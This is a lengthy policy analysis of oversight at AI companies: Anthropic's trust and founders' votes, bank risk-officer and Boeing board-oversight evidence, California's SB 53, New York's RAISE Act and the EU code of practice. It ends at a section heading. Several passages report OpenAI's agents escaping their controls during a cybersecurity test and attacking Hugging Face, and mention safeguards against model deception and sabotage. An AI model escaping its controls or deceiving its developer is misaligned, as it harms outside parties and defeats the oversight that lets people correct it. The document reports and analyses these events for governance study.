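The required majority was still secret in spring 2026. By October the charter contained no way for shareholders to override the trust, according to loops. It allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. Any power to remove the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

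After the share sale, the founders' voting power depends on which shares are counted. On general matters, they have 50.1% of the votes through their special share and about 1.6% each through their own stock, for a total of roughly 61%. Outside investors could not reach even a simple majority without them. If only ordinary Class A shares counted, the founders would have about 22% and everyone else about 78%, which is enough for a two-thirds majority but not an 80% one.

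Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which suggests that outside investors can no longer do so alone. The kill switch seems to have survived the offering, but the founders now share control of it. Fried and Reiter had expected a share sale to dilute the founders' holdings and make it harder for them to block the switch's use. Instead, the special share protects the founders' general voting power from dilution when the company issues more stock.

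Investors have therefore lost much of the protection that Fried and Reiter admired. They must hope that the founders and staff would act for them if the trust became unreasonable. Staff who own shares have a financial reason to do so, as do the founders, although theirs will be weaker if they give away most of their stock as promised.

### The opposite worry

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. At the time, the obvious danger was that large backers such as Amazon and Google would use the failsafe to get rid of the trust. The share sale has made that less likely, because Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which normally carry no votes.

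The danger now comes from inside the company. The trust mainly exists to choose directors who will supervise Amodei. The people who can apparently overrule the trust are his co-founders, most of whom work under him, and employees whose careers depend on the company he runs. They may well care more about safety than a pension fund would, but they would be the least independent judges of whether Amodei himself had gone too far.

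Trustees cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect can, which also weakens the trust's independence. Hastings holds a small amount of stock, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the offering. Liddell, who sits on the safety and risk committee, was considering buying about $3 million of stock. These holdings are modest beside the founders', and directors of most companies own shares. But they mean that everyone with a vote on Anthropic's board may gain financially if the next model is released on time.

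Frazier called the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees' formal powers are also slow to take effect. Besides giving advice, they can only replace directors and wait for the new ones to act. That might work against a chief executive who had been misleading the board for a year, but it would do little to stop a release planned for the following week unless the current directors were willing to vote against it.

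## Boeing and the banks, where reporting lines have been studied

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the leaders of Google DeepMind's safety councils and Meta's heads of child safety all work for the executives whose plans they review. They could presumably object more easily if they reported to the board of directors instead. Researchers cannot test this on the AI companies, because there are only a handful of them, they reorganise often, and they publish little about the decisions they reverse. Banks and aircraft makers have a longer history. Researchers have compared American banks before and during the 2008 financial crisis, and after two fatal crashes, judges and regulators examined how safety information moved through Boeing.

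### Risk officers and the financial crisis

A bank's chief risk officer tracks the losses the bank could suffer across all its businesses. The job brings conflict with traders, who can collect bonuses for risky investments years before those investments fail. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined whether banks that gave this officer more standing fared better in the financial crisis. They studied 72 listed bank groups, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

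They scored each bank every year from 1994 to 2009 on a six-part index. Four parts concern the officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was a senior executive, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance, and whether it met more often than the average bank's. The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% for the average bank.

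Banks with higher scores had lower tail risk the following year. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index is roughly the difference between an average bank and one that outscores five-sixths of the others. It was associated with tail risk about 5% lower when different banks were compared, and 13% lower when each bank was compared with itself over time. On the larger estimate, the average loss on a bad day would fall from 4.7% to about 4.1%. Banks that had scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis.

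The cause is hard to establish. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and treat its risk officer well, in which case promoting the officer at a reckless bank would change little. Some evidence supports this explanation. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks.

To get around the problem, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own attitude to risk should have little effect on what its peers do. Banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result, though they think such changes matter too.

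None of the index's six parts records whom the officer reports to. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined reporting lines in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They collected data on 372 American banks but could establish reporting lines at only 85, mostly larger ones. Shares in these 85 banks lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008.

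Aebi and colleagues allowed for size, capital and other differences between banks. Compared with banks where the risk officer reported to neither the board nor the chief executive, returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. They conclude that chief executives pursue growth and neglect warnings, so the risk officer should be the chief executive's equal and both should report to the board.

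These differences are very large, but only seven of the 85 officers reported to the board and only six to the chief executive. One or two disasters among those six banks could account for much of the result. Those six also had worse returns than banks that had no chief risk officer or one who reported to somebody else. That is odd, because if access to the top helps, the banks without it should have done worst. Aebi and colleagues had no equivalent of the comparison with similar-sized banks, so they could not separate the effect of the reporting line from the effect of the kind of bank that chooses it.

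Their results for risk committees may be more useful. Banks with a risk committee had lower returns than banks without one unless the committee met often, at least seven times a year on their main estimates. The average committee met about four times a year, and so would the quarterly committee at Fernhill, the invented AI company.

### When the law required a risk officer

The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gave researchers a better test by requiring listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also appoint a chief risk officer. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) compares the banks that had to change with banks that already complied and with banks just too small for the committee rule. Of 120 statistical tests, 3% showed that the new committee or officer significantly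 reduced risk, 14% showed that it increased risk, and 83% showed no clear effect.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, also found strong evidence that risk fell after the law passed. A regulator looking only at the banks it had forced to change might therefore have credited the new officers with an improvement that had other causes.

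This is the best evidence on cause, and it is discouraging for rules that only require an office to exist. It does not contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, who also measured the officer's rank and pay. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it can still pay that person modestly and ignore their advice.

A powerful risk officer may not want less risk, either. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017), a study led by the sociologist Kim Pernell, covered the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset), but no more likely to use the safer, traditional kinds.

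Pernell offers two explanations in an account published by the University of Toronto. During the 1990s boom, risk managers kept their influence by promising higher profits for a given amount of risk, so they already favoured derivatives when they took up their new posts. Other managers may also have become less careful once a senior colleague was in charge of risk. Musk was partly warning about this second effect when he said that "everyone's job is safety" at xAI.

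Stulz (2016), in *Risk Management, Governance, Culture, and Risk Taking in Banks*, would not necessarily call the officers' behaviour a failure. He argues that risk management exists to help a bank take risks that bring a reward and avoid those that don't, rather than to reduce its total risk. An AI company could give its head of safety the same role. A reporting line to the board would then ensure that directors heard from someone whose job was to get models released with acceptable safeguards, not necessarily to argue for waiting.

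The bank studies give moderate support to paying a risk officer well and having an expert committee that meets often. The more specific advice that the officer should report to the board rather than the chief executive is based on evidence from 13 banks.

### Ice cream, aircraft and the duty of oversight

Boeing's directors were also challenged in court under Delaware's duty of oversight. The duty is usually named after Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over allegations that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. In 1996 a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. The state's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors breach this duty if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

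Shareholders rarely got such cases past the first stage until *Marchand v. Barnhill* showed how in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and that managers kept the board informed about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream and that the directors therefore had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

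Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Shearman & Sterling's *Mission Critical Board Oversight* (2021) describes the shareholder lawsuit that followed. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not regularly discuss it, and that managers had no standing obligation to report safety problems to them. Boeing's engineers and managers knew of concerns about the plane that never reached the board.

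On September 7, 2021, Judge Morgan Zurn allowed most of the case to go ahead. Zurn found that the shareholders had plausibly alleged both that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored warning signs between the first crash and the second (The D&O Diary, 2021). Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives because the failure to set up a board-level system was the board's, Fortune (2021) reported.

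Zurn had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, as judges do at that stage. The directors responded in the *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification* that the court had seen only part of the record and that they were confident about what the full record would show. The two sides settled in November, before a court could review the full record.

Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement to Boeing, not to the families of the dead. Zurn acknowledged that treating the company as a victim might seem "callous", but a suit of this kind exists to compensate a company for harm done by its own directors. The settlement also included governance changes, which Zurn (2026) lists in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Boeing would have a board safety committee of independent directors, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and different people as chief executive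 and chair. A new safety organisation would report to both the chief engineer and the board committee.

### Engineers who no longer report to the business

Before the crashes, Boeing's engineers reported mainly to the business managers for each aircraft model. An engineer who wanted a redesign had to ask a manager who was responsible for the model's cost and delivery dates. Fernhill's safety team is in a similar position when it reports to the head of product. In September 2019, Boeing moved its engineers under the company's chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive.

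An expert panel later examined Boeing's safety culture for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, in a review Congress had ordered in 2020. The panel paid particular attention to Boeing employees who check aircraft on the FAA's behalf under delegated authority. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to apply the FAA's standards when doing these checks.

The panel reported in February 2024 a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Employees with delegated authority doubted they could raise problems without retaliation, according to Koenig (2024), and constant changes to training and procedures had confused people. A Senate Commerce Committee statement highlighted the finding that staff did not thoroughly understand the procedures of Boeing's safety management system, the company's formal process for identifying and reducing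 hazards.

The panel viewed reporting lines more favourably. Boeing had reorganised the management of employees with delegated authority, which the panel thought had reduced opportunities to interfere with them. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who is sent home first when work is short. A safety engineer can therefore be independent on the organisation chart while their pay still depends on people they may have to overrule.

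The review could not isolate the effect of the 2019 change because the panel had no identical company with unchanged reporting lines to compare with Boeing. Five years may also be too short to restore trust. Still, the findings suggest that moving a reporting line is easier than convincing staff they can use it. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the regulator accepted them all, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

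### A well-informed board and another accident

In January 2024, a few weeks before the panel reported, the cover over an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Accident investigators found that bolts were missing. Workers had removed them during a factory repair, and nobody had made the required record of the job. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors again, and the case went to the same judge.

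This time Zurn dismissed it, in August 2026. The directors had discussed aircraft safety at every board meeting, and the safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Management had to tell the directors about serious incidents within 24 hours if it reasonably could. The directors read regular reports on defective parts, debris left inside aircraft, unfinished work and poor record-keeping. They had approved $100 million for Spirit AeroSystems, the struggling supplier that built about 70% of each 737 MAX.

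The shareholders argued that all these reports were warnings. Zurn found that none had alerted the board to ongoing legal violations or to a risk serious enough to require it to intervene, and that many had nothing to do with the accident. "Delaware law does not hold corporate fiduciaries liable merely because a general risk materialized," she wrote.

The duty of oversight had probably changed how Boeing's board worked, since the directors were much better informed than in 2018. They still did not know about the missing bolts, and twelve part-time directors probably could not have known. Some of the information they received was also ambiguous. In December 2023 the committee learned that employees were using the company's confidential channel for safety concerns less than they had the year before. That could mean there were fewer problems or, as the panel's interviews suggest, that people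 were afraid to report them.

### Why most oversight claims fail

Shareholders who sue directors over failed oversight have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that the directors were careless or wrong. Most Delaware companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. Directors who make a reasonable attempt to set up a reporting system are normally not liable, even if the system works badly.

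The procedure is also demanding because the claim belongs to the company, so shareholders must first explain why the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue. In the 2021 case they did this by showing that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability themselves, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders must make this argument in detail before they can question witnesses, usually from whatever minutes and board papers they can obtain. Blue Bell's and Boeing's minutes helped the shareholders mainly because they contained so little about safety.

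Oversight claims against directors are strongest when a company has broken the law. Directors may not decide that a violation is worth the profit, so once they know about one, they have to act. They may take lawful risks, which are part of running a business. After the financial crisis, Citigroup shareholders argued that its directors had ignored clear signs of trouble in the mortgage market. The Court of Chancery dismissed those oversight claims in 2009, reasoning that the duty of oversight does not make directors personally liable for misjudging a business risk. Citigroup had lost far more money than Blue Bell, but the claims against its directors concerned a business decision, while those against Blue Bell's concerned food safety, which the law regulates.

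### Applying the test to an AI company

Suppose Fernhill launches its office model without fixing the fault its safety team found. Thousands of customers lose confidential data, and Fernhill loses most of its value. Shareholders' chances of successfully suing the directors would depend mainly on what the board had done beforehand.

If Fernhill's board had no safety committee, never discussed safety and learned of launches from the press, the case would resemble the one against Boeing in 2021. Fernhill sells little besides its models, so a court could well treat their safety as mission critical. OpenAI's old board learned of ChatGPT's launch in much the same way, but its nonprofit had no shareholders to sue the directors.

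If Fernhill's directors had received regular safety reports, they would probably avoid liability, even if they had read the full test results, discussed them and chosen to launch anyway. Releasing a product with a known weakness is often lawful, and the court would treat the launch as a business decision that went wrong. That would change if the company's lawyers had warned the board that the launch would break a privacy law.

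Anthropic's directors should therefore find the duty fairly easy to meet, because they have a safety committee and a policy that has entitled them to evidence about releases. The duty would not require them to read that evidence sceptically or to vote for a delay.

*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues for a broader reading. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design features that had harmed a teenage user, and ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. According to the slides, a verdict like this makes a product's effect on its users a legal risk that no board can treat as ordinary business risk, so directors would have to monitor it. The slides add that an overruled request for more safety testing, as alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI*, is the kind of warning that mattered in *Marchand*.

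The argument is reasonable for monitoring. It would be harder to hold directors liable for what they decided after reading the reports, and the second Boeing ruling makes it harder still. New AI statutes could have more effect because they turn some safety choices into questions of legal compliance.

The duty also protects the company, not the public. If a model helped someone attack a hospital and the developer lost neither money nor customers, its shareholders would have no loss to recover, no matter how little the board had known.

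### What carries over to AI companies

The finding that seems most likely to apply elsewhere is that authority depends on more than reporting lines. Boeing's safety staff worried about their pay and jobs after the company changed whom they reported to. An AI company that gives its head of safety a direct line to the board should therefore also decide who sets that person's bonus, who can dismiss them, and whether the directors meet them without the chief executive present.

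Boeing's 24-hour rule would be easy to copy, but a similar deadline would have helped OpenAI's safety committee before the Hugging Face attack only if staff had recognised the early signs as serious. At Boeing, the seriousness of an incident is usually obvious because airlines and regulators notice failures such as a part coming off an aircraft.

Banks and aircraft makers also have regulators that can stop them. An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it, and regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after the 2019 crash. Bank supervisors can restrict a bank's business. A Boeing engineer or a bank's risk officer who objects can cite a rule that an outside authority enforces, while a safety researcher at an AI company often has only the company's own policy to cite. The same reporting line may therefore achieve less at an AI company,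 but it may also matter more because nobody else can catch a mistake.

Researchers will struggle to find out which reporting lines make AI companies safer. Bank losses are measured in dollars, and crash investigators publish their findings, but AI companies largely decide for themselves which incidents count as serious. Share prices are a poor measure of harm, since much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who own no shares in the company. There are also far too few AI companies to compare. Aebi and colleagues started with 372 banks and a crisis that hit all of them at once, but found only 13 whose risk officers had the reporting lines they wanted to compare.

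## Laws that prescribe who inside an AI company answers for risk

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January 1, 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it specifies in much more detail who inside a company should answer for risk.

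### Where the three texts stand

SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the text. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hochul had objected that the legislature's bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law takes its size thresholds and most of its wording from California's law.

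The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most advanced models since August 2, 2025. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice or in some other way. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on August 2, 2026, by demanding information, getting access to models or ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

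The state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to pass a law. Two members of Congress had a draft by June 2026. That same week, OpenAI proposed writing the state laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. No federal statute is publicly known to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

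On September 29, 2026, the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, promising "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### What a company has to assign

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for risk | The company describes its own governance practices | The same, plus three contact people for the regulator | Four responsibilities, spread from the board to working teams |
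| Internal deployment | Risk summaries go to the state, normally every three months | The same, on a schedule the regulator accepts | Risk assessment covers the company's own use |
| Independent assurance | The company describes how it uses outsiders | The same | Internal audit or an equivalent, with outside checks where appropriate |
| Staff who raise concerns | An anonymous channel and a ban on retaliation | No provision | Good treatment of staff counts as a sign of a healthy risk culture |
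| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who checks | The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general | A new office at the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office |

SB 53 lets each company decide who inside it answers for risk. The company must publish a framework that describes its "internal governance practices" for carrying out the framework's processes, and how it reviews safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself. It could apparently comply by stating that its chief executive makes these decisions alone.

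An earlier version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have required companies to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The amended law requires only three contact people, the first of whom answers the regulator's inquiries and need not have any authority over a model. Companies must also name their main owners, but a publicly traded company has to name only those with an interest of 50% or more, according to the New York State Senate's text of the amendments. If "interest" means shares and not votes, Meta would not have to name Mark Zuckerberg, because he controls most of the votes but owns far less than half of the shares.

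The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides the work into four responsibilities. It presumes that a company complies if it assigns them like this:

1. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
2. The executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates.
3. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This person must not also run research or products.
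4. A chief auditor or similar person informs the board whether the whole arrangement works.

This closely resembles the scheme Schuett proposed for AI companies. Under the code, management should also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Few companies had promised anything similar. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks, the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic's framework described such a post in detail.

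At Fernhill, the invented AI company, the safety team at first reported to the head of product. Fernhill could keep that arrangement under SB 53 if it described the arrangement. To benefit from the EU code's presumption, it would need an executive without product duties to monitor the risk. That would remove the conflict between monitoring risk and meeting the launch date, but the new executive could still report to the chief executive and lose the job for objecting.

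Both states will receive information about internal deployment that the public has never had. In California, a company can choose another reasonable reporting schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York the regulator must agree to the change. Both laws exempt these reports from public records requests, so outsiders will not be able to compare them with what companies publish.

The state laws require much less on outside testing. A company must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it could apparently report no involvement if that were true and consistent with its framework. Under the EU code, a company that used no outside evaluator is expected to justify this to the AI Office.

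### How an anonymous report reaches the directors

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules for developers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A company may not punish these employees for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with the problem, or use a contract to stop them from doing so.

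Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. A report moves through it in three steps:

1. The employee submits a report, in good faith, without giving a name.
2. The company sends the employee an update every month on its investigation and on anything it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

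The third step addresses a problem that OpenAI's old board described, since the directors should receive the report itself and not only a manager's summary. But the law does not specify who runs the channel or require the directors to discuss or act on a report.

The directors might also wait up to a quarter to see an anonymous report. Fernhill's researcher had two weeks before launch, so customers might already be using the model by then. The fault, which let a web page steal a customer's files, would probably not count as a catastrophic risk. The researcher could still use the channel if Fernhill had skipped a review that its own framework required, because that would break the law. Such a report could matter to the directors personally, since the duty of oversight applies most strictly to those who knowingly ignore a legal violation.

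It is unclear which directors at OpenAI would receive the reports. OpenAI names an operating subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as responsible for complying with SB 53, but the company's safety committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, would be entitled to see a report that reached the directors of OpenAI Group, but he might not be entitled to see one that reached only the subsidiary's managers.

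An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. These rules give strong protection against dismissal, but they help only people who recognise a danger, and OpenAI's staff did not recognise one in May 2026.

The RAISE Act has no equivalent section, although anyone can report an incident to New York's new office. The EU code lists active reporting channels and freedom from retaliation as examples of a healthy risk culture. Its drafters considered existing whistleblower protection inadequate and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel.

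### What the laws leave alone

None of the three texts requires an independent director or gives any particular person or body the power to stop a model. The EU code comes closest to requiring a reporting line. It bars the executive who monitors risk from running research or products, but does not specify whom that executive reports to. A board committee that only stays informed, like Microsoft's, could probably provide the oversight the code describes.

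The code does restrict the company as a whole. A company that follows it may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary withhold, restrict or recall it. The company sets the criteria and makes the judgement, so executives who want a release may decide that the rule permits it. But they have to tell the AI Office how they decided and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

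The state laws cover a narrow range of harm. They would not apply to Meta's decisions about companion chatbots for teenagers unless the harm reached the threshold for a catastrophe. SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, which limits its use in a dispute over military work.

Even the Hugging Face attack may not have been a reportable incident in California. Most of SB 53's incident categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did escape their controls, but they were in a cybersecurity test, and lawyers could argue over whether they deceived anyone. The EU code is clearer, giving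 a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved.

### Fines beside revenue

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

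Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or $1 million about every 16 minutes. Meta, with revenue of roughly $200 billion in 2025, took in $1 million in less than three minutes. By contrast, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million for Anthropic and $6 billion for Meta.

A state could claim several violations at once, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. For companies of this size, the investigation and the bad publicity would probably cost more than the fine.

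### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the framework's required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model. Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

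OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had no definitive test of such independence. It relied instead on indirect tests and the judgement of its staff, including the Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

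OpenAI's interpretation may be what the framework's writers intended, but the company published the clarification only when it released the model. A court might still accept the interpretation, because SB 53 excuses statements about compliance that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework, which is a separate violation. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

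### OpenAI's second framework

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same name as Microsoft's safety framework. The document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the one it must produce under the EU code. OpenAI still uses its separate Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

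Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the old one. Three differences bear on who has to approve or check a model:

- **Internal deployment.** The Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI uses internally. The new framework covers them only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. SB 53 mentions that danger as just one example of the internal risks a framework must address, so OpenAI's wording may be narrower than the law.
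- **Outside testing.** The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators. Under the new framework it "may solicit" their input.
- **The Safety Advisory Group.** On the critics' reading, the Preparedness Framework makes the group responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. In the new framework, the group's recommendations inform the company's written reasons for accepting a risk.

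The new framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release. It is unclear whether this reference makes the appendix enforceable.

The new framework assigns responsibility mainly to companies rather than individuals. OpenAI Ireland Limited answers for compliance with the EU code, and its board oversees risk "for EU purposes". The Foundation's safety committee sees important changes to the framework, but OpenAI's legal department manages the updates. The AI Office may know more, because the EU code entitles it to an unredacted version.

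### Modest promises and an enforceable minimum

As the critics point out, SB 53 has a weakness in that a company can be fined for breaking a promise in its framework but not for leaving the promise out. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise less. OpenAI published the narrower document less than four months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which is consistent with this incentive.

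There are other explanations. OpenAI needed a document for the EU before enforcement began in August, and the new framework is broader in places. It covers manipulation of the public and gives loss of control its own risk levels, although OpenAI describes much of this work as exploratory. It also commits the company not to release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. OpenAI still acted on the Preparedness Framework in August, when it restricted its work on Astra.

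SB 53 may also give the voluntary framework some legal weight. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If OpenAI falsely told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general could argue that the company broke the law.

An enforceable minimum matters most for companies that would otherwise promise little. A large developer can no longer operate without a framework or weaken one quietly, the way xAI gave up its public benefit status. The developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. But the law provides no review of whether the justification is good enough, so a company could still withdraw a promise like Anthropic's commitment to pause.

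Legislators could reduce the incentive to promise less by specifying what a framework must contain. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice in every area would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, so a higher minimum seems feasible. In May 2026 Senator Gounardes introduced a bill in the New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), to set minimum standards for frameworks.

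### Investigations so far

There is no public record of a fine under SB 53, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. The main official actions concern the Hugging Face attack. On August 3, 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, wrote to Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General's office, 2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve its records, including any staff warnings that testing needed more safeguards, and to stop testing its models on advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it could do so safely. They also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

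The attorneys general asked for a halt that SB 53 does not authorise anyone to order. They relied on their general powers, citing possible breaches of consumer protection and data privacy laws.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29. His office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement did not mention SB 53. The lawsuit he filed in November alleges public nuisance and unfair competition. The Federal Trade Commission is separately investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories over dangers to consumers, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

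From January 2027, California must produce annual summaries of the safety incidents companies report and the reports protected employees make to the state. The summaries will leave out names, so they may show how often staff raise concerns but not at which company.

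## Outside assessors and proposals for an independent power to stop

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. He cited early signs of AI improving itself and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Amodei had seen little sense in similar proposals in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own. He now thought that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent the time on safety, as Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes*.

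Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sets out the essay's three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on shared safety standards and limits.
3. Governments extend the agreement to other countries, including authoritarian ones.

The first step is the only one a company can take alone, and Amodei committed Anthropic to it at once. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with "employee-like access", but he did not share Amodei's view that the companies needed an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but proposed no policy of his own that day. In July he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis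 of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but warned against leaving control to a handful of companies.

Many of their employees had already asked for something similar. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 staff of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder who approves its model releases, was among them. But slowing down would be expensive. In the eleven months to August, Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion, according to an estimate cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues.

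### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

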